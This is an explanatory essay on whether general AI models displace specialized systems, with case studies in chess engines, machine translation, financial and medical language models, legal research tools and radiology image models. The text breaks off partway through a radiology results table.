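In the March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward), argued from cases like chess and Go that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder to use more computing power. Eventually a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes the program. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers usually design for the amount they have now.

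The history of position evaluation in chess engines fits Sutton's argument well. People wrote Deep Blue's evaluation function, AlphaZero learned its own, and Stockfish's developers eventually removed their handwritten one. Sutton also counts Deep Blue as a victory for search over human knowledge, but it is a weaker example because it combined search with thousands of hand-set features and chips made for chess.

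Stockfish's search only partly fits this pattern. People wrote its chess-specific rules for abandoning some lines and extending others, yet it has beaten Leela's more general search since 2020. Computation also helped, because volunteers donate computer time to test each proposed change over thousands of games. The best engine thus combines learned evaluation, human-designed search and a great deal of computation.

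The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week that the winning methods still depend on human design. In image recognition, for example, engineers build networks on the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. AlphaZero's designers likewise gave it the rules, a network suited to board-shaped input and a search procedure. MuZero removed only the need to supply the rules. These methods also needed cheap computation, but general processors were improving slowly by then, and AlphaZero got its speed from specialized chips.

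Sutton's claim is about methods, not individual systems. Frontier general models take far more computation to train than any chess engine, but they are not the best chess players because only a tiny part of their training concerns chess. Leela's network trains only on chess. Stockfish also uses computation during play, examining millions of alternatives before each move.

Specialized engines are also cheaper. Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 35 cents a game, while Stockfish is free and runs on a phone. Even if a general model played as well as Stockfish, a chess website would have little reason to pay for it, except to explain moves in words. Lichess still uses Stockfish to analyze its users' games.

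## Pooled training data in machine translation

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so practice at chess did not improve play at Go. Early translation software had the same limit. Developers built a separate program for each pair of languages, and sometimes for a single kind of text. One of the most reliable, METEO, began translating Canadian weather forecasts from English into French in 1977.

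The idea came from a junior translator who asked TAUM, a machine translation group at the University of Montreal, for help with the forecasts. The group won the contract in May 1975 and took two years to get a program into operation (Thouin, 1981).

TAUM had already tried to write grammar rules for English as a whole. According to Kittredge (1981), the rules became so numerous and complex that no computer could load them all into working memory, and the grammars were still incomplete. Forecasts needed far fewer rules. METEO's dictionary had about 1,500 entries, many of them place names, and most words had one possible meaning. In a forecast, "heavy" describes rain or snow, not the weight of an object. Sentences followed a few patterns, usually without a verb, as in "cloudy with a few showers". TAUM's linguists could therefore write rules for most of what a forecaster was likely to type.

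METEO was also dependable because it left any sentence with a misspelling or an unknown word for a human translator. In the early years, translators handled about one sentence in five.

METEO translated over 11,000 words a day, 365 days a year, according to Macklovitch (1984), or about 4 million words a year. The government's Translation Bureau, with about 1,800 employees, translated 276 million words in 1981–82, so METEO translated as much as 26 average employees, though its text was unusually easy.

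The approach did not extend far. From 1977, TAUM worked on a similar program for aircraft maintenance manuals, which have a much larger vocabulary and longer sentences. The output needed so much correction that using the program cost more than human translation, and the project ended in 1981.

METEO ran until September 30, 2001, when a competitor's program replaced it after an open government tender. This change of supplier is not evidence that a general system had displaced a specialized one. But learning methods were catching up. *The Long-Term Forecast for Weather Bulletin Translation* (Langlais, Gandrabur and colleagues, 2005) describes a combination of a memory of past translations, a statistical program and a small neural network, with results comparable to those of the system in daily use, so a developer with an archive of translated bulletins no longer needed linguists to write the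 rules.

### From separate rules to one shared model

SYSTRAN, the best-known general translation program of METEO's time, also ran on hand-written rules. The US Air Force used it for Russian texts from 1970, and the European Commission bought it in 1976. Its developers had to write dictionaries and rules for every language pair. Outside a narrow subject, most words have several meanings, and SYSTRAN often chose the wrong one.

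IBM researchers developed statistical translation around 1990, replacing the rules with probabilities estimated from existing human translations, such as the proceedings of Canada's parliament. To translate a French sentence f, the program looked for the English sentence e with the highest P(e) × P(f|e), where P(e) is the probability of e as an English sentence and P(f|e) is the probability of f as a translation of e. Later versions matched short phrases instead of single words. Google Translate adopted this method in 2006 and dropped SYSTRAN the next year. Statistical systems needed millions of translated sentences for each language pair, so they did badly with small languages. They also scrambled word order when related words stood far apart.

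Neural translation uses a network that processes the whole sentence before it writes any of the translation. In 2016 Google reported that its neural system made about 60 percent fewer errors than its phrase-based one on simple, isolated sentences. A network trained for one language pair still needed plenty of text in that pair. It could also leave out or invent content in fluent sentences, and readers notice these errors less easily than scrambled grammar.

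Pooling reduces the amount of translated text each language pair needs. Among 33 languages there are 33 × 32 = 1,056 directions of translation, and most have little translated text. Developers can train one network on all the pairs they have, labeling each sentence with its target language. All the languages then share the same weights, the numbers adjusted during training. When training changes the weights to handle Russian word endings, it also changes how the network handles Belarusian, which has similar endings and many similar words. The network therefore needs fewer Belarusian examples than one trained only on Belarusian translations.

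In 2016, Google researchers trained one network to translate Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. It could also translate Portuguese directly into Spanish, which it had not been trained to do, though less well than by going through English. In 2019, Google trained one model on 25 billion sentence pairs in 103 languages. Translation improved most for languages with little data. For languages with plenty of data, it was at first worse than with separate models, because all the languages shared the same weights, and it recovered only when the researchers made the model much larger.

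Frontier general models pool even more data, because they also learn from text in a single language. A Spanish medical textbook can help a model write Spanish discharge instructions even if nobody has translated it. These models can also follow directions about tone and terminology, and use the rest of a document to settle an ambiguous word. But they need far more computing power, and they sometimes add comments, invent content or refuse to translate. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the program of the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), lists a set of test texts made to catch these faults.

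A pooled model can also produce text in a larger neighboring language instead of the one requested. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used automatic quality scores to help choose the best of seven models' translations for each of 3,277 documents. Language-identification software flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Nine of the 154 were false alarms, with Indonesian misidentified as Malay. Most of the languages with real errors had a neighboring language with far more training data, and the quality scores rewarded fluent text without accounting for its language.

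### The WMT rankings

Every year WMT's organizers collect new texts, give teams about two weeks to translate them and have people judge the results. They also include translations from commercial services and general AI models that did not enter. In 2023 they titled their report on the general task "LLMs are here but not quite there yet".

The 2024 task covered 11 language pairs and included eight large language models and four online translators, according to *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024). Annotators marked each error as minor or major and gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in nine of the 11 pairs. Unbabel built its Tower model by training Meta's general model Llama further on translation. Tower ranked first by automatic scores but below Claude in the human evaluation.

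For 2025 the organizers chose harder texts, and 60 systems covered 30 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). People judged 16 of the pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of them. In ten of those 14, it matched or beat the human translation, according to Localazy's *The Great LLM Translation War Pt 2* (2026). Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, whose neural engines were built only for translation, scored below large language models on every task, according to Dranch's *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025). Tom Kocmi, the lead organizer, warned in an interview with the trade publication Slator that claims of human parity are unreliable. The human translators had worked under time pressure, and the rules did not let them start from a machine draft.

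The 2026 task had 23 language pairs, including new ones into Kazakh, Thai and Northern Sámi. WMT (2026) added written instructions to each text, such as a glossary or a required tone, and counted ignoring them as an error. Annotators judged translations of the spoken texts against the original video, although the systems received an error-prone automatic transcript. Teams could enter a separate track for models with openly available weights and fewer than 20 billion parameters.

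Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the human scores for 16 of the pairs. People who translated from scratch scored highest, although human entries existed for only six pairs: English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese; Czech into German; and Chinese into Japanese. Several machine systems scored close behind. The table gives their approximate scores on about 7,450 passages, calculated from the gaps that Kanojia and colleagues report.

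| System | Type | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 82.7 |
| TRIVE | Agent that merges and checks translations | 82.6 |
| Wayfinder | Agent that combines and checks translations | 82.6 |
| Lumen | Translation model with 14 billion parameters | 82.4 |
| UvA-MT | Combination of two general models | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General model | 80.2 |
| Kanojia and colleagues' selection | Best of seven models, chosen largely by automatic scores | 75.9 |

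The top four systems are too close to separate. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a simple form of absorption, in which general models translate a text, try to improve the translation, and then compare the versions in pairs. But Lumen, a dedicated model, matched systems that are probably many times its size.

The team's own entry fell behind mostly on passages where the automatic scores had picked a translation from one of five smaller open-weight models. On those passages it scored 65.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.5. Two of the five, Google's TranslateGemma and Tencent's HY-MT1.5, were also dedicated translation models, and documents taken from them averaged only 54 and 53. They ran with their own fixed prompts, which may explain part of the gap, since the test graded how well models followed instructions. Lumen's makers had trained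 it to follow instructions, according to *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026).

Automatic judges ranked these systems very differently. MetricX, a widely used automatic score, rated TranslateGemma above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model as judge, which placed human translation from scratch in the middle of the table, although the human annotators had ranked it first. Rankings based on human scores also depend on how the scores are weighted. Human-corrected machine translation ranks eighth if every passage counts equally but second if every document does, because each spoken text was one long passage.

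Human scoring may also be too coarse for systems this good. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that WMT's own annotations could separate eight systems into only two groups, while a more detailed protocol separated them into seven. It also reports that machine translations now beat the human reference on accuracy, though systems that led on one measure often trailed on another.

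### Small models made from general ones

Lumen, Tower and TranslateGemma are general language models that developers trained further on translations. Developers often also teach such models to imitate a stronger one. In research, they have largely replaced the older neural engines. Their purpose is narrow, but they still benefit from the general model's pooled data.

The newest example is Tencent's Hy-MT3, which covers 102 languages, up from 38 in the previous version. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports average scores on four sets of tests from two automatic judges:

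| System | Type | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 89.9 | 82.2 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | Translation | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| iFlytek Translator | Translation service | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| Microsoft Translator | Translation service | 71.1 | 69.9 |

Tencent built the first judge, and WMT26 has just shown how far automatic judges' scores can differ from human ones. The first judge also averages scores from two models, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was among the systems tested. Its translations got the highest average, 94.1. The large gap between the commercial services and the rest is more trustworthy, because it appears in both judges' scores and human judges found a similar gap in 2025.

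Whether Hy-MT3 trails the best general models depends on the language. It ties with GPT-6.1 Sol on translation to and from Chinese in the 33 main languages, but scores 83.9 against 92.1 on translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh or Cantonese. Tencent left Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi out of its WMT26 test. One WMT26 team still built its Northern Sámi system from dictionaries and hand-written rules.

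The small model Hy-MT3 beats some models that use more than 30 times as much computing power per translation. The general models in the table also spent extra computation on reasoning before they answered. Tencent adapted Hy-MT3 for video games, where one broken formatting tag can crash the program. In its makers' human evaluation, it did as well as or better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Discharge instructions and asylum claims

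In 2021 Breena Taira and colleagues tested Google Translate on common instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. Volunteers who spoke the languages judged whether 400 translations kept the meaning. Overall 82.5 percent did, but the rate ranged from 94 percent for Spanish and 90 percent for Tagalog to 67.5 percent for Farsi and 55 percent for Armenian. In one Armenian translation, an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain became an instruction to take an anti-tank missile. Accuracy across languages roughly followed the amount of text the system had to learn from. Google has since replaced the engine, so these figures are only a baseline for current systems.

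A 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in *BMJ Quality & Safety* compared Google Translate with GPT-4 on the 316 sentences in 50 sets of real discharge instructions. Professional translators translated the output back into English, and physicians checked it. GPT-4, the general-purpose model, was more accurate in all three languages tested. It was accurate on 97 percent of sentences in Spanish, 95 percent in Chinese and 89 percent in Russian, compared with 96, 90 and 80 percent for Google Translate.

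A patient receives a whole set of instructions, though. If a set has about six sentences and 3 percent of sentences contain an error, the chance of at least one error in the set is about 17 percent. The study found errors in 16 percent of GPT-4's Spanish sets and 56 percent of its Russian sets. Physicians judged that at most 6 percent of sets in any language contained an error that could cause harm. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But Tencent's automatic check found accuracy errors in 56 percent of the previous Hy-MT model's outputs on everyday text, and the 43 percent reduction Tencent reports for Hy-MT3 would still leave errors in about a third.

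In law, a small change in wording can decide a case. Rest of World reported in 2023 that a US court had rejected a Pashto-speaking refugee's asylum claim because her written statement did not match her interviews. She had told interviewers that she went through one event alone, but a translation program had changed "I" to "we" in the statement.

Legal terms also differ between countries that share a language. Child custody is *Obsorge* in Austrian law and *elterliche Sorge* in German law. A pooled model has seen far more text from Germany, so it may choose the German term for an Austrian court. A WMT26 test suite covers legal terminology in varieties of German. In a separate task on specialized terms, the organizers concluded that finding the right term is harder for these systems than using it.

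### The US rule on human review

In 2022, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a rule requiring human review of some machine translation. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* quotes HHS's reason, which was that every study the department had reviewed found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Those studies all predate today's general models.

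HHS finalized the rule in April 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs. The rule covers hospitals and other providers that receive federal money, federal health programs and the insurance marketplaces. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three cases, which LanguageLine's *Section 1557 New Rule Unveiled to Enhance Nondiscrimination in Health Care* lists:

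- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

Discharge instructions normally meet at least one of these conditions.

The requirement still stands, although a federal court voided other provisions of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026). President Trump's March 2025 order making English the official language revoked an earlier order on language help in federal programs but did not change this regulation.

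Regulators approve a medical device for an intended use, but translation products need no approval under this rule. A hospital may use a frontier general model, a dedicated one or Google Translate, as long as a qualified person checks the text. The rule therefore protects translators' work, although their job shifts from writing to checking, but it does not protect specialized software from general models. Checking does not remove every error. In the WMT26 scores, 10.8 percent of the passages that people had corrected still scored below 50.

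### Different outcomes for different uses

In everyday translation, general models have displaced the older engines in quality rankings, but the older products remain. Google announced in December 2025 that it was bringing Gemini to Google Translate, absorbing a general model into the existing app. DeepL kept its product by training its own language model for translation.

Companies that translate large volumes of text, such as game publishers, have a reason to keep dedicated models, which cost less and can run on the company's own computers. General and dedicated systems coexist there, and both depend on pooled data because the dedicated ones start from general models. For languages with very little text, general systems still coexist with hand-written rules and dictionaries.

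In the United States, machines can draft medical translations, but a qualified translator has to review the most important text. General models could take over all the drafting without displacing that translator. A court or asylum office that accepts an unchecked translation lacks this safeguard, and the applicant may not read English well enough to find an error.

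## Domain-trained language models and the next general release

The strongest dedicated translation models were built from general ones, so their makers can rebuild them whenever a better general model appears. Around 2022 and 2023, some firms in finance and medicine made a bigger commitment by training large language models on text from their own fields, expecting them to beat general models at work in those fields. In the two best-known cases, BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2, a general model did as well or better within the same year.

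Training on a field's text helps a model compared with general models of the same size. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical versions of open models beat general Llama 2 models of the same size on every test of clinical reasoning. But GPT-4, a general model, beat all of them.

OpenAI could afford a stronger model because it spread the training cost over customers across fields, as Intel did with its processors. A general model also learns from much of a field's public text, such as journals and textbooks, and picks up skills like arithmetic and reading tables from other material. A domain model stops improving when its training ends, so its owner has to pay for a new one to keep up.

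### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg sells financial data and news, and its analysts have collected financial documents for about forty years. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used that archive to build a model with 50 billion parameters. The company collected 708 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 363 billion from financial documents dated 2007 to 2022 and the rest from general sources such as Wikipedia. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that training took 650,000 GPU hours and cost about $2.67 million.

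The archive was not very exclusive, since web pages made up 82 percent of the financial text and Bloomberg's own articles and analyses made up just over 1 percent.

Wu and colleagues argued that general models could not replace domain-specific ones. Compared with three open general models, BloombergGPT won four of five public tests and narrowly lost the other. It did best on Bloomberg's five private sentiment tests, in which a model judges whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country, averaging 62 points against 36 for the best rival. But BLOOM, a general model with more than three times as many parameters, was slightly better at finding names in Bloomberg's own documents. Wu and colleagues did not test GPT-4, which OpenAI released the month the paper appeared.

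That summer, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran GPT-4 on the five public tests. The table shows scores out of 100. The first row is the percentage of correct answers, and the others are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses items or adds wrong ones.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
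|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment toward a particular target | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |

The comparison is inexact. Bloomberg had not released its model, so Li and colleagues copied its scores from the original paper, which used its own random selection of test sentences for the sentiment tasks. They also could not run GPT-4 on Bloomberg's private tests. But both models answered the same public questions about company reports, and the 33-point gap on those questions is too large to be explained by small differences in method.

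GPT-4 had more trouble against small models trained for one task, which clearly beat it on headlines and name-finding. The winning name-finder was very narrow, though. It had learned from agreements much like those in the test, and the same kind of program scored only 17 when trained on general text.

### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by training its general model PaLM 2 further on about 193,000 medical examples, nearly all of them multiple-choice exam questions. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that it scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, up from 67.2 percent for the first Med-PaLM. However, the paper also lists 86.1 percent for the base version of GPT-4, only about five fewer correct answers.

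Six months later, Microsoft researchers raised GPT-4's score without changing the model. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes their method, Medprompt. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning for a large pool of practice questions, and the researchers kept only those it answered correctly. For each exam question, software found the five most similar of these and put them in the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 answered five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the researchers took the most common answer.

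GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent on MedQA with Medprompt, compared with 81.4 percent with five fixed examples. Medprompt made 27 percent fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2 and used five model calls per question, while Google's most elaborate method used 44. Reasoning written by GPT-4 also scored 3.1 points higher than reasoning written by clinical experts.

Medprompt's lead over Med-PaLM 2 was negligible on some of the nine sets of medical questions, with a tie on one and a margin of one question out of 500 on another. Medprompt also used medical data, since its practice questions came from the same collections as the test. But the method needs no medical expertise, and it also worked for law and accounting. Nori and colleagues found no sign that they had fitted their prompts too closely to the test, but they could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen some questions in training. They warned that multiple-choice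 scores do not show how well a model would work in a clinic. Google had also tested long answers to patients' questions, which the Medprompt study did not do with GPT-4.

Medprompt soon lost its lead too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a general model trained to reason before answering. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found in *From Medprompt to o1* that it scored 96.0 percent on MedQA with a plain prompt, and that adding five examples lowered the score. The model also answered 98.2 percent of questions correctly on Japan's February 2024 licensing exam, compared with 92.7 percent for a GPT-4 model with Medprompt. That exam took place after the cutoff for o1-preview's training data, so memorized answers cannot explain the result.

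### Assistants for doctors

Most specialized assistants now use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the passages the search finds. OpenEvidence does this with medical literature, and US physicians send it more than a million questions a day.

A June 2026 study from the hospital system NYU Langone found that general models outperformed specialized medical tools. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Eric Oermann and colleagues compared the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models won on 500 benchmark questions, but other AI models had graded those answers, and peer reviewers noted that general models may have trained on the benchmarks. The stronger evidence came from 100 questions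 based on real physicians' queries, where three blinded physicians rated each answer. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann said they had made the required disclosures.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, physicians preferred OpenEvidence, the specialized product, to three general models. On accuracy, they preferred its answer to Claude Opus 4.8's in 38 percent of comparisons, and many of the rest were ties. Averaged over the three general models, OpenEvidence won 25 percentage points more often than it lost on accuracy, and 39 points more often on the quality of its sources. But OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it.

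Each side won on questions from its own users. The NYU questions came from a workplace version of ChatGPT, and the others came from OpenEvidence's platform. The source of the questions cannot fully explain the results, since OpenEvidence also won, by a smaller margin, on questions from the public benchmark HealthBench.

A general model did best in a German test of treatment plans for 20 fictitious breast cancer patients. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists ranked answers from ChatGPT-5 Thinking, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which is certified as a medical device in the European Union. ChatGPT came first in 135 of 140 rankings. Its answers averaged 927 words, against 322 for OpenEvidence and 419 for Prof. Valmed. Length may have helped, since physicians in the OpenEvidence survey tended to rate longer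 answers as more accurate and complete. The researchers also removed all citations to hide which system wrote each answer, so the specialized products got no credit for their references.

In another test, GastroGPT, a model customized for gastroenterology, scored 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, while general models scored 5.6 to 7.8. GastroGPT's developers ran the test, and the sample was small.

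These results don't show that either kind of system has displaced the other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and researchers have little evidence on whether any of these tools improves patients' health. Many doctors use both kinds. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical research center, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for tricky cases.

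### False citations in legal research

Lawyers need citations to real cases that support their arguments. Legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, search for relevant documents and use a language model to write an answer. Magesh and colleagues tested such tools in what *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) calls a landmark study. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), even though vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. A hallucination here could be an invented case, an error about the law, or a real citation that did not support the claim.

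General models without such a database did worse. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes a 2024 study that asked them about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. The studies of models with and without a database asked different questions, so the gap between their figures is only a rough guide to how much retrieval helps.

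Newer general models do not always cite more accurately than older ones. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. Supplying the law in the prompt works better. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), every model made fewer false references when its prompt included legal text along with example answers. In the same study, 67 percent of the models' references to past cases were false, compared with 15 percent of their references to statutes.

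*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports over 400 court cases worldwide involving AI-invented citations or statutes, mostly from consumer chatbots. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. More lawyers and litigants now use AI, so the growth in cases does not prove that error rates have risen. Specialized products cause some of these problems too. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

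These studies do not compare the newest general models, with web search on, against current legal products. The older results show an advantage for legal tools, but not whether it has lasted.

### Which parts are still specialized

General models have most clearly replaced specialized ones as the language model inside these products, as in the clinical assistant Doctorina. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tests models on questions from meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. The best medical model it tested had 70 billion parameters and only matched a general model with 14 billion.

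Narrow text-processing tasks are an exception, as they were in finance. GPT-4 scored 71 on finding disease names in text, while the best specialized system scored 90, according to *Large Language Models in the Clinic*. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that task-specific models still beat newer general ones at a related task, matching medical terms to entries in standard vocabularies.

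Specialized systems still have an advantage in the documents they can use. The general models in OpenEvidence's survey could search the web, but they trailed most on the quality of their sources. Westlaw and Lexis also own case summaries and indexes that a web search does not reach.

General models can also do some of the checking. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* cites an evaluation in which systems of cooperating agents used over ten times as many tokens as the language model alone but were only modestly more accurate. People remain responsible for the final check. The State Bar of California has proposed a rule that would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, whichever product they used.

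General models have more trouble taking over the workflow around an answer than producing the answer. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 clinical tasks. Claude Opus 5 made the right diagnosis in 90.7 percent of them but met all the requirements in only 29.4 percent. It scored 89.9 percent on asking the patient the essential questions but 44.1 percent on using tools. A specialized product can supply the missing steps with ordinary software, though better general models may need less of this help.

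### A forecast from 2023

In *Does one large model rule them all?* (2023), Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia predicted that specialized AI systems would do most well-defined, high-value work, while general models would handle the many smaller and less clearly defined tasks. The essay appeared on the website of Samaya AI, Maithra Raghu's company, which builds specialized AI for finance.

They argued that specialization improves quality, and that every improvement matters in valuable work. They also argued that owners of private data would build their own systems to avoid sharing it. If someone put a future GPT model into a specialized product, they expected developers to find its weaknesses and then replace it or surround it with specialized components.

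Their argument about private data fits BloombergGPT closely, but GPT-4 beat that model on most public tests. In medical question answering, general models replaced specially trained ones, the reverse of what they had imagined. Coding assistants, one of their examples of high-value work, now run largely on general models, though developers tune some of these further for coding.

The forecast was more accurate for whole products. OpenEvidence is specialized and heavily used, and self-driving cars, another of the essay's examples, still rely on systems built for driving. But the essay counts any product that combines several models and other software as specialized, even if it relies mainly on a general model. By that definition Doctorina supports the forecast, and few commercial products could count against it.

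The use of specialized tools has tracked how well defined a task is more closely than how valuable it is. Rodman uses the specialized tool for drug doses, where the question is clear and the answer is in a reference work. He uses a general model for second opinions on difficult patients, which are at least as valuable.

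## Reading medical images with single-task, radiology and general models

The scans that radiologists learn from, unlike medical textbooks, are mostly held in private hospital archives, so a company with access to those archives should have a bigger advantage over general models than Bloomberg had with its financial documents. The evidence for this conflicts. In June 2026 the Australian company Harrison.ai reported that its radiology model had passed half of a set of mock exams, while leading general models had passed none. By July a laboratory in India had reported that general models came closest to radiologists on difficult scans and that models trained for medicine did worse.

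### Computer-aided mammography

Hospitals used specialized software on scans long before either test. In 1998 the FDA approved a product that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, or breast X-rays. It looked for two common signs of cancer, clusters of calcium specks and dense masses. The radiologist first read the images unaided, then checked each mark and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began paying extra for the software, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

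Most of the software's marks were false. If it puts two false marks on each woman's images and five in 1,000 women have cancer, a radiologist reading images from 1,000 women has to dismiss about 2,000 false marks and sees at most five correct ones. The radiologist will usually have found most of those cancers already.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on 429,000 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, *specificity* (the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, which meant 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about 20 percent. *Sensitivity* (the share of cancers that radiologists caught) rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

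Constance Lehman and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2015 with 626,000 digital mammograms and found that the software had no benefit. Radiologists caught 85.3 percent of cancers with it and 87.3 percent without it. A product can therefore account for most of the use in its market without helping patients.

After AlexNet's success in 2012, developers stopped specifying warning signs by hand. They trained neural networks on thousands of scans labeled with the right answer, and the networks learned which patterns mattered. Progress looked so fast that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals stop training radiologists.

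Newer single-task software has done better in mammography. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, whereas in standard care two read every mammogram. This cut the reading work by 44 percent, and radiologists found 29 percent more cancers than in standard care.

### What each kind of model takes in and puts out

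| | Single-task model | Radiology model | Frontier general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One kind of scan | Several kinds of scan, earlier scans, the patient's history and a typed request | Pictures of any kind and any text |
| Output | A probability for one finding, often with its location | A draft report or an answer to a question | Any text, including a diagnosis |
| Training data | Scans with labels for that finding | Scans with radiologists' reports | Broad public and licensed data, with some medical images |

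The maker of a single-task model sets a cutoff, and the software raises an alert when the model's estimated probability of the finding exceeds it. A lower cutoff catches more cases but produces more false alarms. The model can report only what it was trained to find, so a bleed detector will not flag a tumor on the same scan.

Harrison.ai already sells software that looks for a fixed list of findings. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) argue that finding these is only one part of a radiologist's job. A radiologist also compares the scan with earlier ones, considers the patient's history and writes a report. Radiology models and general models can attempt all of these tasks because they combine a language model with a vision network, which turns an image into lists of numbers.

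Most of these vision networks take flat images, so they suit X-rays better than CT scans, which can contain several hundred slices. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that anyone can download from Google, accepts at most 85 slices per request, according to *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). If a chest scan has 340 slices one millimeter apart, the software sends the model only every fourth slice, and a two-millimeter spot can fall between two of them.

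### Harrison.Rad 1.5

Harrison.ai released Harrison.Rad 1.5 for research only. It reads mammograms and ordinary X-rays of most body parts, but not CT or MRI scans. The company trained it on about 6.5 million studies (a study is all the images from one examination) in three stages:

1. Engineers trained an existing language model further on radiology reports.
2. They trained the vision network on about six million pairs of images and reports. For each image, the network had to tell the true description from false ones. The false descriptions started out easy and became harder, until some read almost like the true one but differed in a detail that would matter to a doctor.
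3. They trained the combined model on about 18 million conversations built from real cases, with extra examples of rare conditions.

The company also offers an agent setup, Harrison.Rad 1.5+, in which software consults other Harrison.ai models when the task calls for them.

UK radiologists qualify by passing an exam set by the Royal College of Radiologists. The real exam papers are not public, so Mall and colleagues assembled 16 mock sheets of 25 abnormal X-rays each. The models described what each X-ray showed, and a language model marked each answer from 0 to 5, mainly on the diagnosis. The pass marks for the sheets averaged 73.2 out of 125.

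| Model | Median score out of 125 | Sheets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 with agent setup | 86.5 | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
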